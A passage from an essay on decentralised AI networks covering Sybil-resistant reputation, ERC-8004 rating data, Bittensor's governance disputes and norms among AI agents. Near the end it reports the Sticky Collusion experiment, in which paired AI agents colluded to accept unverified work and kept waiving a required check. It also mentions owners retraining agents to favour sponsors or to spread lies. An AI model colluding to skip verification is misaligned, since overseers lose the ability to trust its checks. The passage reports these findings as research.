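If every account starts with equal trust, 600 fakes leave the three honest traders with a combined 0.4 percent of the total. If only Ann and Ben start with trust, the fakes get only what passes through Cara's rating. The ring still more than doubles Dan's score, because trust that reaches him circulates among his own accounts instead of returning to Ann and Ben, but expanding it from six fakes to 600 doesn't raise his score further.

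This protection depends on somebody choosing Ann and Ben. Cheng and Friedman (2005), in *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms*, prove that no symmetric measure of reputation can resist false identities. A measure is symmetric, as Traupman explains, if relabelling the accounts leaves their reputations unchanged, so that only the pattern of ratings matters. An attacker can use fake accounts to copy the whole network, including its most respected member. The pattern of ratings around that member's copy matches the original, so a symmetric measure has to give both the same score.

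Some measures avoid this by measuring trust from the point of view of the person who asks. Suppose that Ann would trust Cara with up to $10 and Cara would trust Dan with up to $2. If Ann's software lets trust flow only up to these limits, at most $2 of trust can flow from Ann to Dan, and links between Dan and his fake identities do not raise that amount. The software also has to subtract what Ann loses, or each fake could cheat her of another $2. Cheng and Friedman give conditions under which measures based on paths or flows like these are safe from false identities.

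The drawback is that nobody has a single public score. Ann and a stranger in another country may see very different figures for Dan, and a newcomer whom none of Ann's contacts has dealt with gets nothing from her. *MeritRank* (Nasrulin, Ishmaev and Pouwelse, 2022) describes a trade-off between making a reputation system widely usable, avoiding trusted parties and resisting Sybil attacks. It tolerates Sybil attacks but limits what attackers can gain.

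Goertzel's own, earlier answer was that networks of people and AI agents should reach agreement on the basis of reputation. He proposed this with Kolonin and two other colleagues in *A Reputation System for Artificial Societies* (2018). All four worked for the foundation behind his network, SingularityNET. They claimed their method was harder to manipulate than existing systems, but had only initial results. *A Liquid Democracy System for Human-Computer Societies* (2022) describes later versions, which extend PageRank, the method Google first used to rank web pages. It reports tests on real and simulated social networks and marketplaces.

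PageRank works much like EigenTrust with equal starting trust, so any version that treats all accounts alike has the weakness that Cheng and Friedman identified. Giving more weight to ratings that follow large payments would help only a little, because a ring of fake accounts can pass the same $100 around repeatedly, paying only the transaction fees.

### Agents that can be copied, sold or retrained

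People and companies change slowly, so their past behaviour helps predict their future behaviour, but an AI agent can change completely in an afternoon. Its owner can also run a thousand copies of it, and if one cheats, partners have to decide whether to blame the other 999. The owner can replace the model behind a trusted name with a cheaper one or retrain it to favour a sponsor. The owner can also sell the name, and the highest bidder may be someone planning a fraud much bigger than any of the deals that earned its good record.

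Punishment also has to fall on the owner, because an agent that its owner can delete and replace may have nothing to lose. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) argues that a name or wallet address is not enough to identify an agent. An agent's identity should link its operator, its model or software version, its service address, the payments and tasks it is allowed to carry out, and evidence of its past behaviour. Partners could then treat a new version partly as a newcomer, and count any copy's cheating against its operator. Checks like the fingerprints described earlier could help confirm which model was running.

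An AI agent can read thousands of reports about a partner before every deal, whereas medieval merchants waited weeks for a letter. News of cheating could therefore reach nearly everyone at once, though this would help only if agents acted on what they read.

Researchers test this with donation games, in which one agent can give something up so that another gains more, and the recipient cannot repay the favour directly. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026) had self-interested language-model agents play such games and write gossip about one another. According to *The Reciprocity Gradient* (2026), gossip could sustain cooperation when each agent read the others' messages before acting. In a similar 2007 experiment, people relied on gossip even when it was sometimes wrong.

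In at least one condition of *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, some models almost always cooperated while others never did. A network in which owners chose their own models could therefore include agents that reacted very differently to the same threat. Owners might also tell their agents to spread lies about competitors.

Gossip can fail even among honest agents if they disagree. Suppose Ben refuses to help Cara. Agents that think Cara is a cheat will approve, but those that think she is honest will distrust Ben, so the disagreement about Cara spreads to Ben. Hilbe and colleagues showed in 2018 that the best-known rules for judging others can break down in this way when agents have private and incomplete information. *The Reciprocity Gradient*, which describes their result, examines whether agents can discover reputation-based cooperation through training alone, without being given a rule or a pretrained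 language model.

### ERC-8004 in its first months

The largest real test of reputation among AI agents began on 29 January 2026, when developers introduced the ERC-8004 standard on Ethereum. It provides for three public registries, for agents' identities, ratings and independent checks of their work. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined every registration and rating on three blockchains, Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Base, up to 13 May. The registry for independent checks was not yet in use on any of them.

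| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file that lists a service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Reviewers who seem to be coordinated | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents left with no ratings without them | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of submitting a rating | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

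Only about 12,000 of the 173,473 registered agents had a valid file and offered a service. Most of the others were placeholders. On Ethereum, 1 percent of the wallets held 58.5 percent of the identities, partly because some platforms register agents in bulk for their users. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* cites a study by Mafrur and Khusumanegara that also found many registrations and little activity.

The ratings are worse than the registrations. Xiong and colleagues looked for groups of reviewers whose wallets were first funded by the same source. Such wallets may still have different owners, since a currency exchange can fund many unrelated customers, but the researchers also found groups that gave long lists of agents similar scores and the same labels. Between 98.7 and 100 percent of ratings included no evidence that the reviewer had ever used the agent, and only 6.2 percent of reviewers on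 Base had any record of the kind of payment that agents there usually accept.

ERC-8004 does not let owners rate their own agents, but an owner can get round this by using another wallet. The registry accepts almost any number as a rating and can report a plain average. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9, and a single rating of about −155,000 would have reduced its average to zero. Some developers use the same field for revenue in dollars, so an average can mix money with marks out of 100.

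Using the median instead of the average would limit the damage from one extreme rating, because an attacker would need about as many ratings as everyone else combined. But at Base's prices, 1,552 ratings would cost only about $4, so Xiong and colleagues also recommend making influence more expensive as the value at stake rises, requiring evidence of a real transaction, and limiting the influence of each person or source of funds instead of each address. Owners could meet the evidence requirement by hiring their own agents from a second wallet, so the limit on each person seems the most important of these changes.

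ERC-8004's designers warned against trusting unfiltered averages. They expected other services to decide which reviewers to trust, but those services have barely begun to appear. The standard was also less than four months old, and the researchers could trace only about 70 cents in payments to the median agent on Base. That was still 259 times the cost of a fake rating. Agents that handled large sums would attract far more determined attackers.

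ERC-8004 also treats an agent's identity as a token that its owner can transfer. A transfer clears the agent's payment address so that customers do not keep paying the old owner, but the ratings stay with the identity. The file that describes the agent can also change. A high score may therefore belong to an agent with a new owner and a new model.

### One person, one credential

Limiting each person's influence requires a way to tell people apart. Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024), in *Personhood credentials*, proposed digital credentials that let users show online services that they are real people without revealing who they are. In the system that *Personhood Credentials* (2025) describes, an issuer checks that someone is a real person and has not enrolled before, and the user keeps the credential. A service, such as a marketplace for AI agents, accepts a zero-knowledge proof, which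 shows that the user holds a valid credential without revealing which one.

The credential can also generate a different permanent name for each service. If the marketplace bans someone for cheating, they can't return under a new name, but the marketplace can't link their name there to the one they use on a medical forum. These are the free but irreplaceable names that Friedman and Resnick had in mind. They would also let newcomers start with some trust, because someone who cheated couldn't rejoin as a newcomer.

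For AI agents, the credential would identify the person behind them. That person could run a thousand agents, but they would all share one reputation, which the owner would lose if any of them cheated. People could still rent out their credentials. A fraudster could pay a thousand poor people a few dollars each to use theirs, and those people would lose their reputations instead of the fraudster.

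Checking that nobody enrols twice usually means collecting something that people cannot change. One scheme uses the pattern of the iris, which people could not replace if the records leaked. The zero-knowledge proof hides a person's identity from the services, but it does not limit what the issuer learns at enrolment. Even without a person's real name, a marketplace that sees all their deals under one permanent pseudonym can learn a lot about them. People would also find it harder to escape a false accusation, which Abūn ben Sadaqa could not fully do even after clearing his name.

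The issuer is the kind of authority that Douceur's result shows is needed, and it could easily become a chokepoint. A government that issued the only credential could refuse one to its opponents, shutting them out of every network that required it. It could also issue credentials to invented people. Several independent issuers would make both abuses harder. If five issuers did not compare records, one person could get five credentials, but a network can withstand five false names much more easily than five thousand.

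## Internal government: how networks fall under a few owners

The members of a decentralised network have to decide whose credentials to accept, how to pay members, how to spend shared money and when to change the software. If a few rich members make these decisions, the network becomes a small plutocracy, the form of rule it was meant to prevent.

### The iron law of oligarchy

The sociologist Robert Michels believed that every large organisation ends up under a few leaders, which he called the iron law of oligarchy. In *Political Parties* (1911) he studied Germany's Social Democrats, who campaigned for democracy and might have been expected to run their own party democratically. Their members could not all meet to settle every question, so they elected full-time officials. These officials became skilled at politics and controlled the party's money and newspapers, while ordinary members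 had jobs and little time for meetings. The officials became very hard to replace and began to care more about keeping their posts than about the party's aims.

A few people can come to control a network without anyone being rich or ill-intentioned. Most members of a software network cannot judge a proposed change to the code for themselves, so a developer who understands the code is the nearest equivalent of a party official.

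The iron law of oligarchy has exceptions. In *Union Democracy* (1956), Lipset, Trow and Coleman described an American printers' union in which two permanent parties regularly replaced each other in office. The union's leaders earned about as much as working printers, so those who lost an election gave up little income.

Aaron Shaw and Benjamin Mako Hill tested the iron law of oligarchy online in *Laboratories of Oligarchy?* (2014), using records of 683 wikis (websites that readers can edit). As wikis gained contributors, they became less likely to appoint new administrators. The existing administrators did more of the editing on pages about how the wiki was run, and undid more of the work of experienced members who were not administrators. Some of this could be good management, since larger wikis may need more policing. But power still became concentrated among early members, even though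 contributors were unpaid and could easily leave.

### Why small cost advantages matter

Where a network pays its members, differences in cost can concentrate it even if nobody seeks power. Bitcoin's miners compete for new coins by running specialised computers, and each can expect a share of the coins equal to its share of the computing power. Nick Arnosti and Matthew Weinberg modelled this competition in *Bitcoin: A Natural Oligopoly* (2018). When a miner adds machines, it wins more often but lowers the reward per machine for everyone, including itself. It therefore stops expanding at a market share of

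s = 1 − c/r,

where c is the miner's cost for a unit of computing power and r is the reward that each unit earns. A miner whose cost is at least r does not mine at all.

Suppose that the cheapest miner pays $1.00 a unit, the next $1.05, and so on in steps of five cents, with hundreds of people waiting to join at higher costs. The model gives these shares:

| Cost per unit | Share of mining |
|---|---|
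| $1.00 | 25% |
| $1.05 | 22% |
| $1.10 | 18% |
| $1.15 | 14% |
| $1.20 | 11% |
| $1.25 | 7% |
| $1.30 | 3% |
| $1.35 or more | 0% |

Only seven people mine, and three of them together have a majority of the computing power. In general, if one miner's costs are 20 percent below those of another who is still mining, the lower-cost miner must have at least 20 percent of the total. Economies of scale concentrate mining further. If reward depends on computing power raised to an exponent α greater than 1, at most α/(α − 1) miners can keep mining, which is 11 when α is 1.1.

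A network that pays for AI computing from a fixed budget would face the same pressure, because computers cost less to run in a warehouse with cheap power nearby than in a city flat. In the model, however, the miner with the lowest costs can buy any number of machines at the same price. Someone with an idle laptop may have very low costs but has only one machine, so a network that could use such laptops might stay more dispersed than the table suggests.

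Real mining is about as concentrated as the model predicts. Gencer and colleagues found in *Decentralization in Bitcoin and Ethereum Networks* (2018) that the top four miners had over 53 percent of Bitcoin's computing power in an average week, and the top three had 61 percent of Ethereum's. Most of these were pools, whose members combine their machines and share the income. Makarov and Schoar examined the individual miners within pools in *Blockchain Analysis of the Bitcoin Market* (2021), and estimated that about 50 of them still had close to half of Bitcoin's capacity.

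Pool members can leave, which limits what a pool's operator can do. When a pool called GHash.io briefly reached half of Bitcoin's computing power in 2014, it caused an outcry, and its share later fell. This limit doesn't apply to someone who owns half of the machines outright, because they don't depend on members.

### Why rules that favour the poor invite false names

A network could try to correct such differences by paying small participants more for each unit they contribute. Suppose it pays 5 percent on an account's first 1,000 tokens and 1 percent on the rest. Somebody with 10,000 tokens earns 140 by keeping them in one account, but 500 by splitting them equally among ten. Rich participants can therefore collect the higher rate meant for poorer ones by posing as several people.

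Yujin Kwon and colleagues generalised this problem in *Impossibility of Full Decentralization in Permissionless Blockchains* (2019). They call a network well decentralised if many people take part and the richest have only slightly more power than the rest. To reach this state reliably, a network needs a "Sybil cost", meaning that one person must pay more to run several accounts than several people would pay to run one each. Without it, the chance of good decentralisation has an upper limit that depends on the gap between rich and poor participants and is close to zero when that gap is large. Kwon and colleagues knew of no way to impose a Sybil cost without a trusted authority, which is the difficulty Douceur found with identity.

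A network doesn't need near-equality to prevent control by a few, though. It only has to keep any small group from holding a majority, which it could do even with considerable inequality among its members. The result therefore rules out near-equality, but not necessarily every useful degree of dispersal.

### Whether staking makes the rich richer

Ethereum stopped mining in 2022 and now chooses validators according to the tokens they have staked. This does not increase a large holder's share if new tokens are issued in proportion to holdings, although critics say it makes the rich richer because people with more tokens receive more new ones. Someone with 10 percent of the tokens who receives 10 percent of the new ones still has 10 percent. Roşu and Saleh showed in *Evolution of Shares in a Proof-of-Stake Cryptocurrency* (2021) that each investor's expected share stays constant and that actual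 shares stabilise in the long run.

Luck can still matter a lot in a young network. Suppose two people start with one token each, and a lottery weighted by their holdings gives out one new token at a time. In the long run, the first person's share is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100 percent. If they start with 100 tokens each, that share will probably end up between 43 and 57 percent. Networks that issue large rewards while few tokens exist therefore risk creating a dominant owner by chance.

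The argument that shares stay constant also assumes that everyone stakes all their tokens and has no fixed costs. If rewards are 4 percent a year and running a validator costs $200 a year, a person with $5,000 of tokens earns nothing after costs, while someone with $1 million earns 3.98 percent. Small holders can avoid the cost by delegating their tokens to a professional operator, but that often gives the operator their votes. Lido, a service that pools stake, handled almost a third of all staked ether in 2023, though it divided the work among many operators. Staking seems to preserve an unequal distribution more than it creates one, so it matters who received the first tokens and on what terms.

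Tokens can also carry votes on how to spend shared money. Organisations run this way are called decentralised autonomous organisations, or DAOs. The analysis company Chainalysis examined ten large DAOs in 2022 and found that fewer than 1 percent of token holders had 90 percent of the voting power.

Low turnout makes control cheaper still. In July 2024, a group of investors proposed that Compound, a lending network, put $24 million of its own tokens into a scheme the group had designed. The proposal passed by about 682,000 votes to 634,000, so about 7 percent of the 10 million Compound tokens were enough to win. The group gave up the money within days, after other members offered to work on a way of sharing income with token holders.

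### Stake and rewards on Bittensor

Bittensor, the network on which Covenant AI trained Covenant-72B, has more than one kind of owner. It consists of subnets, which are separate markets for tasks such as training models or storing data. In each subnet, miners do the work and validators score it. The network regularly issues new units of its token, TAO. Until February 2025, miners received 41 percent of these, validators and the people who delegated tokens to them another 41 percent, and the subnet's owner 18 percent. Validators' scores counted in proportion to their stake.

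Lui and Sun (2025), in *Bittensor Protocol*, examined 6.7 million daily records from all 64 subnets between March 2023 and February 2025. They work for FLock.io, another company in decentralised AI. In the median subnet, the top 1 percent of wallets held 90 percent of the stake and received 24 percent of the rewards. In more than half of the subnets, fewer than 1 percent of wallets could together form a majority.

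The 90 percent figure overstates inequality among the people who voted in Bittensor, because it includes many miners who need little stake. Among validators alone, the top 1 percent held 66 percent of the stake in the median subnet. Both figures are for wallets, but one person may have several, and a validator can vote with tokens that belong to many others.

Lui and Sun also measured how closely stake, rewards and performance moved together, using correlations, where 1 means a perfect match and 0 means none.

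| Correlation | Validators | Miners |
|---|---|---|
| Stake and reward | 0.80 to 0.95 | 0.50 to 0.80 |
| Performance and reward | about 0.50 | 0.10 to 0.30 |

Lui and Sun conclude that stake drives rewards much more than quality does. This is convincing for validators, whose pay depends directly on their stake, but less so for miners, because in their formulas a miner's own stake does not affect what it earns. Successful miners may hold more stake simply because they kept their earnings in the network. The measure of quality is also weak, since it records whether validators agreed with one another, not whether the work was useful.

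One of their results goes against Michels. Stake was less concentrated in subnets with more wallets and in older subnets, where the Herfindahl index levelled off after six months at about 0.08, equivalent to about twelve equal owners. But these figures only cover stake inside subnets, and somebody else could change the rules of the whole network.

### Who could change Bittensor's rules

Bittensor's own documentation, as edited in February 2026, described a network still run by its founders. Three trusted developers, called the Triumvirate, held the keys to its most powerful commands, and any two of them could change the protocol. The Opentensor Foundation, set up by the original team, had appointed all three. Only approved machines could add blocks to the ledger. The documentation called this arrangement operationally centralised and presented it as a stage towards full decentralisation.

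Control of upgrades had a Nakamoto coefficient of 2, meaning two parties acting together could decide them, no matter how many thousands of wallets took part. The network failed the stricter test by Ovezik and colleagues if the foundation could direct the people it had appointed.

Members also had less formal say than before. In December 2024, Bittensor's *Governance* page stated that a change needed approval from a majority of the Senate, a group of the validators with the most stake behind them. By mid-2026, according to a later version of the page, developers had removed the Senate from the software and the network had no voting.

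### Covenant leaves

On 9 April 2026, Covenant AI's founder, Sam Dare, announced that the company was leaving Bittensor. The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026) reports his main charge, that co-founder Jacob Steeves controlled the Triumvirate and made changes whenever he liked. Dare also accused Steeves of four hostile acts against Covenant. Steeves replied the next day, according to The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit* (2026).

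| Dare's charge | Steeves's answer | What remained unsettled |
|---|---|---|
| Steeves suspended payments of new tokens to Covenant's subnets | He has no power to do so, but he sold some of their tokens, which affected the payments as any sale does | Whether his sales explain the whole loss |
| He took away Covenant's right to moderate its own channels | He briefly stopped Dare from deleting honest criticism, then restored the right | Whether the deleted posts were honest criticism |
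| He withdrew support for Covenant's infrastructure | He was not sure what this meant | Whether it happened |
| He used large token sales to put pressure on Covenant | He sold less than 1 percent of what he had invested in Dare's teams | His motive |
| He controls the Triumvirate | None | Whether it is true |

BTC-ECHO's *Schwere Vorwürfe gegen Bittensor* pointed out at the time that nobody had independently confirmed Dare's accusations.

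The written rules help reconcile some of the two men's statements. Since December 2025, a subnet's share of new tokens had depended on how much TAO flowed into or out of it, so a large investor could reduce a subnet's income by selling, without any special key. Steeves said he had no privilege beyond those of normal token holders. That may be literally true, but few of them owned enough to have the same effect. Any two members of the Triumvirate could have changed the payment rules directly. Whether Steeves could have done so depends on whether the charge he left unanswered is true.

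Dare's conduct is also in dispute. *The Bittensor Schism*, published by TAO Daily, a news site for Bittensor's supporters, reports that he sold subnet tokens worth about 37,000 TAO, or roughly $10 million, within hours of the announcement. Many investors accused him of attacking the network as cover for cashing out. The sale doesn't settle whether they were right, since someone who believed Dare's charges would also have wanted to sell. Another subnet's owner claimed that Steeves had built the first versions of two of Covenant's three subnets and given Dare the key to one of them for free.

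### What changed afterwards

TAO fell from $338 to $285 within two hours and was at about $262 the next day. TAO Daily reports estimates that the subnets' own tokens lost over $300 million. The network survived, and had more than 100 active subnet teams in September, according to a press release from Bittensor Commons (2026), which promotes the network. Dare said Covenant would continue its research elsewhere.

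The main reform addressed Covenant's conduct more than Steeves's. Learn Bittensor's *Conviction* explains that an owner who abandoned a subnet could keep collecting 18 percent of its new tokens. *The V431 Upgrade* (Arbos, 2026) describes the July change that let people compete for ownership. They could lock up a subnet's tokens in support of an account, and that account's influence, called conviction, grew the longer the tokens stayed locked. Once a subnet was a year old and total conviction passed 10 percent of its tokens, the account with the most conviction became the owner. TAO Daily's *Const Unveils Bittensor's Most Aggressive Governance Roadmap Yet* notes that takeovers could begin only after someone used the network's most powerful keys to enable them.

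In August the developers made takeovers harder. A single account now needed more than 18 percent, and Bittensor's *Conviction Normalization* (2026) calculates that this raised the median cost of taking over one of the 88 eligible subnets from 1,765 to 3,915 TAO. On 21 of them, nobody could buy enough tokens on the market at any price. An owner's tokens count immediately, while a challenger's take about 43 days to gain most of their weight, so an attentive owner with enough tokens can always stay ahead. The existing owner led on every eligible subnet. The reform can replace an owner who has abandoned a subnet, but only with whoever commits the most wealth.

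The same holders kept the keys to the whole network. Learn Bittensor's *Governance Plan*, updated in August 2026, describes a replacement for this arrangement that was not yet in use. Only a selected group of up to 20 people could make proposals, and two of the Triumvirate's three members would have to approve each one. Up to 32 large validators and subnet owners could then review it, and it would take effect automatically unless at least 51 percent voted against it.

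Replacing a member of the Triumvirate would apparently follow the same process, so two of the three would have to agree. The February version was stronger on this point because it would have let the large validators and the subnet owners each replace one member every six months. Blockworks' *Bittensor Token Transparency Filing* reports that Steeves hopes to decentralise the protocol fully by around December 2027. Until then, Bittensor's members have to trust a few people to give up power on schedule, which Michels would not have expected them to do.

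### Quadratic votes, caps and lotteries

Quadratic voting is designed to let people express how much they care without letting the rich buy every decision. Casting n votes on one question costs n² credits, so one vote costs 1 credit and ten cost 100. Each extra vote costs more than the last, and people stop buying when another vote is no longer worth the price to them. Someone who cares twice as much will therefore buy about twice as many votes. Democrats in Colorado's House of Representatives used the method in 2019 to choose among spending bills, giving each legislator the same number of credits.

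If people pay in tokens, quadratic voting still favours the rich, but less than ordinary token voting does. Someone with 10,000 tokens can cast 100 votes, while someone with one token can cast one. Under ordinary token voting, the ratio would be 10,000 to one.

False identities undo this. One person needs 10,000 credits to cast 100 votes, but 100 false identities can cast one vote each with a total of 100 credits. In general, somebody who divides B credits equally among k identities gets √(kB) votes. The method is therefore much safer among Colorado's legislators, who cannot create false identities, than in a permissionless network.

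Caps on stake have the same weakness. Lui and Sun propose ignoring any stake above the 88th percentile, the level that 88 percent of wallets do not exceed. In their data, this raises the share of wallets needed for a majority from 1–2 percent to about 20 percent. But they assume owners would not react. If the cap were 100 tokens, an owner of 1,000 could divide them among ten wallets and keep every vote. The 20 percent of wallets could then belong to the same people as the original 1–2 percent. Splitting tokens among wallets can also defeat gentler rules that count each extra token for less.

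Random selection deals more directly with Michels's worry, because people who serve briefly have less chance to become entrenched. It also makes it harder for a small faction to take control. A faction with 10 percent of members has less than a one-in-a-million chance of a majority on a randomly chosen panel of 25, though at 40 percent the chance rises to about 15 percent. The faction could reach 40 percent by using false names, and a lottery that favours people with more stake reproduces the distribution of wealth. Panels of amateurs may also rely on the permanent developers for advice, so the developers could keep much of their influence.

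All three remedies therefore depend on knowing that each member is a separate person. Proof of personhood could make them work, but it would give power to whoever issues the credentials.

### When leaving is a real threat

Members who cannot outvote their leaders may still be able to copy the software and start again without them, which programmers call forking. In 2020 the entrepreneur Justin Sun bought the company behind Steem, a social network with its own blockchain, and gained a large block of tokens, which the network's elected operators froze. Three cryptocurrency exchanges then used their customers' deposits to vote the operators out. Many members copied the software and the ledger to create a new network, Hive, which kept everyone's balance except those of Sun's company and some of its supporters.

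Leaving a network is easiest when its valuable parts can be copied, as Steem's posts and balances could. A group that leaves an AI network can take open model weights and code, but not the processors, the customers or the income from the old token. Covenant took its team and research when it left Bittensor, but the payments that had attracted its contributors came from Bittensor, so Covenant would have to find another way to pay them.

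How strongly the right to copy a network's code restrains its leaders also depends on how many others contributors expect to move to the copy. Suppose a contributor to an AI network earns $100 a month when it has all the customers, and proportionally less if they split between the network and a copy. Moving to the copy costs a contributor $10 a month. If contributors expect half the customers to move, they would earn $40 each on the copy after that cost, so they will leave once the old network's leaders take more than 20 percent of the $50 they would earn by staying. If they expect only a fifth to move, they would earn $10 on the copy, so the leaders can take up to 87.5 percent of their $80 before they would gain by leaving, and the right to copy the code hardly restrains them.

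Bitcoin shows how much depends on these expectations. According to In Bitcoin We Trust's *Bitcoin Has No Leaders. So Who Just Fired Luke Dashjr?*, Dashjr lost his post as an editor of Bitcoin's official proposals in August 2026, after a change he supported to the network's rules had stalled. No rule clearly gave anyone the authority to remove him. Contributors argued about his removal on a mailing list, and somebody withdrew his access. Nobody can stop him from publishing his own version of the software, but that gives him little power unless many others run it.

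Leaders have most to fear while their network is one of several, because contributors and customers can leave for another. If one network came to supply most of a society's AI, as some advocates hope, few people would risk being among the first to leave. If that network had also split its model among its members, as Pluralis proposes, members who left could not take the model with them.

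## Ethics: norms among many AI systems with different owners

The members of a network can vote on how their AI agents should behave, but each owner still controls their own agent. An owner who finds a norm inconvenient can retrain an open-weight model, replace it or just give it new instructions. A norm will therefore last only if owners gain by keeping it, or if others can deter them from breaking it.

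To help a society resist centralised control, AI agents would have to keep agreements, leave other people's machines and property alone, refuse to help anyone seize power, and not cover up for agents that do. They would not have to share a religion or a political outlook. Advocates of decentralised AI disagree about where these norms would come from.

### Trade without agreeing on values

Mark S. Miller, Allison Duettmann and Christine Peterson want a single minimal rule, that all dealings should be voluntary. People normally agree only to deals they expect to gain from. Voluntary deals therefore tend to make some people better off without making anyone worse off, whatever each of them values, as Duettmann (2024) explains in *Gaming the Future*, a summary of their book. Foresight Institute's *WELCOME NEW PLAYERS*, the book's chapter on AI, argues that an AI that wants ever more resources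 is no threat if it can get them only by trading, so nobody has to judge its goals.

The rule assumes that each party has more to gain from trading with the others than from robbing them. According to the book, this could stop being true if one party grew nearly as big as the rest of the world combined. The rule can therefore help preserve an existing dispersal of power, but it cannot create one.

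Requiring consent also doesn't protect people outside the deal. Two sellers can voluntarily agree to raise their prices, and their customers will pay more. The rule doesn't guarantee anyone a living either. The book points out that people could still gain by specialising and trading even if AI did everything better than they could. But the gain might be too small to live on, which is one of the outcomes Kulveit and colleagues fear.

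Keeping promises may be easier for software than for people. Alice can program her agent to hand over her half of a project as soon as Bob's half arrives, and Bob can read the program before he agrees. The Foresight Institute chapter cites research by Andrew Critch and colleagues suggesting that agents able to prove facts about each other's code might cooperate where they would otherwise cheat. The chapter warns that such agents might cooperate with one another better than people can. For now, this works only for short, simple programs, because nobody can prove what a language model will do from its billions of weights.

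### Rivals that expose one another

The science fiction writer David Brin doubts that built-in ethical codes would restrain very capable AI, because it would find loopholes as human lawyers do. In *Give Every AI a Soul* (WIRED, 2023), he proposes making AI systems compete to police one another. Each would be a separate individual with a registered name, would be about as strong as its rivals, and would earn memory or processing power by exposing rivals' misdeeds. He argues that only AI will be fast enough to catch other AI, and that rivalry between lawyers, companies and experts already restrains powerful people.

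Suppose an agent stands to gain $1 million from a fraud that ten other agents have noticed. It can afford to pay them at most $1 million in total to keep quiet, so at least one of them will get $100,000 or less. A reward of slightly more than $100,000 would persuade that one to speak. With a single witness, the reward would have to exceed $1 million. Rewarding witnesses therefore depends on having many who decide independently, and ten agents with the same owner count as one witness.

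Brin concedes that clever systems could forge a registered name, so he would tie each AI's identity to specific hardware. Customers and rivals could contact that hardware to confirm who they were dealing with, and they would refuse to do business with any AI that wasn't tied to hardware in this way. He leaves open who would decide whether an accusation was true, and he gives no method for keeping the rivals equally strong. A judge with the power to hand out computing resources would be an obvious target for anyone seeking control.

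*Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026) tested whether AI agents monitor each other. Pairs of agents had to reject each other's work unless they had seen its complete record, which was always too long to send. They earned points for judging the work correctly, and most pairs soon began to accept summaries instead. After the agents learned that the points had stopped, pairs from three different models still accepted unverified work in 56, 100 and 97 percent of rounds. Wiping the agents' memories ended the habit every time.

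This counts against Brin, but less than it seems to, because the agents were ignoring a rule they could not satisfy and the work they accepted was usually sound. When Cahyono let complete records through and planted faulty work, agents that had colluded accepted only 2 of 135 faulty pieces. They had become lax about procedure but could still recognise bad work when they had the evidence.

### Values from many people

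In *Why “Everyone Dies” Gets AGI All Wrong*, Goertzel thinks an AI's values will depend on its design, who owns it and what it does while it is learning. He expects an AI that learns by teaching and healing people to develop a habit of helping them. He also argues that AI is much less likely to develop narrow, destructive goals if thousands or millions of people contribute to it and govern it.

He doesn't expect companies to do this unprompted. In Digital Disruption's *Godfather of AGI on Why Big Tech Innovation Is Over*, he says that a company selling advertisements would not want a truly empathetic AI, because it might realise that a customer was better off not buying. He also says that most DAOs are fake democracies in which two founders hold most of the tokens. His own networks give one vote to each token, which he considers the wrong kind of democracy for guiding an AGI's mind. He is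 therefore setting up a separate network with one vote per person. It will need a way to tell people apart, and he accepts that it will be worse at raising money.

Participation shapes an AI's values only if participants influence what it learns. The people who trained Covenant-72B supplied the computing power, but the system assigned them their data, so adding a thousand more participants would not have broadened the model's values. The owner of a copy can also undo the result later, however widely people take part in training.

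Goertzel also believes that intelligence and compassion tend to grow together, as they did from reptiles to mammals to humans. Experiments with language models suggest otherwise. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) gave models from seven families a game in which each player could contribute to a common fund or live off the others' contributions. Models trained to reason at length often failed to sustain cooperation, while traditional models did better. Goertzel can answer that language models only predict text, and that he is designing his own system, Hyperon, for self-reflection and moral agency, though he accepts that this guarantees nothing.

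Researchers in pluralistic alignment try to build models that serve people with conflicting values. In *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024), Taylor Sorensen and colleagues describe three versions. If asked whether assisted dying is wrong, a model could set out the range of reasonable views, answer from the standpoint of a group the user chooses, or give each answer as often as people in a given population would. Developers have a commercial reason to try this because their customers disagree with one another.

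But a model that adopts any user's values will also adopt a swindler's, so its developer has to set limits and thereby decide which views count as reasonable. The results can also be shallow. The AI Alliance's culturally specific training, for example, had no significant effect on a model's behaviour outside surveys. Even if pluralistic alignment worked perfectly, it would not require many owners, because a single company could use it to please everyone while keeping control of the model.

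### When shared rules hold without a ruler

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied fisheries, pastures and irrigation systems whose users had governed themselves, some for centuries. In the Swiss village of Törbel, a rule from 1517 let each citizen send only as many cows to the shared summer pasture as he could feed through the winter. Villagers could check whether people followed the rule because everyone knew who the citizens were and anyone could count their cows.

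In *Governing the Commons* (1990), Ostrom identified eight principles that such long-lasting systems tend to share, and *From Firms to Computation* (2025) lists them in full. Four are most relevant to whether AI agents could keep norms without a ruler.

| Principle | What it requires | Whether AI agents satisfy it |
|---|---|---|
| Clear membership | Everyone knows who may use the resource | Not in permissionless networks |
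| Monitoring | Those who watch the users answer to them | Partly, since agents can check work quickly but may excuse one another |
| Graduated penalties | Small penalties come first, and larger ones for serious or repeated offences | Unreliably, since some models ignore small penalties |
| Local rule-making | People bound by the rules can change them | Yes in small experiments, with mixed results |

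Membership is the hardest condition to satisfy. According to *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026), people who share AI have to settle both what they are pooling, such as text, weights or compute, and who belongs to the group. A permissionless network is designed to let anyone join, so it leaves membership unsettled. Open membership does no harm to open weights, because copying them takes nothing from other users. But newcomers can use up shared compute, and fake accounts can ruin a shared record of reputation.

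In Cahyono's experiment, deducting 10 points each time an agent accepted unverified work had no significant effect on any of the three models. Adding a message that explained the violation cut joint acceptance from 83 to 19 percent in one model, but only to 82 and 86 percent in the other two. However, a correct verdict also earned 10 points, so the fine did little more than cancel the reward, and a larger fine might have worked. Another principle, that rules should suit local conditions, seems to have mattered more, since the trouble started with a rule that no agent could obey.

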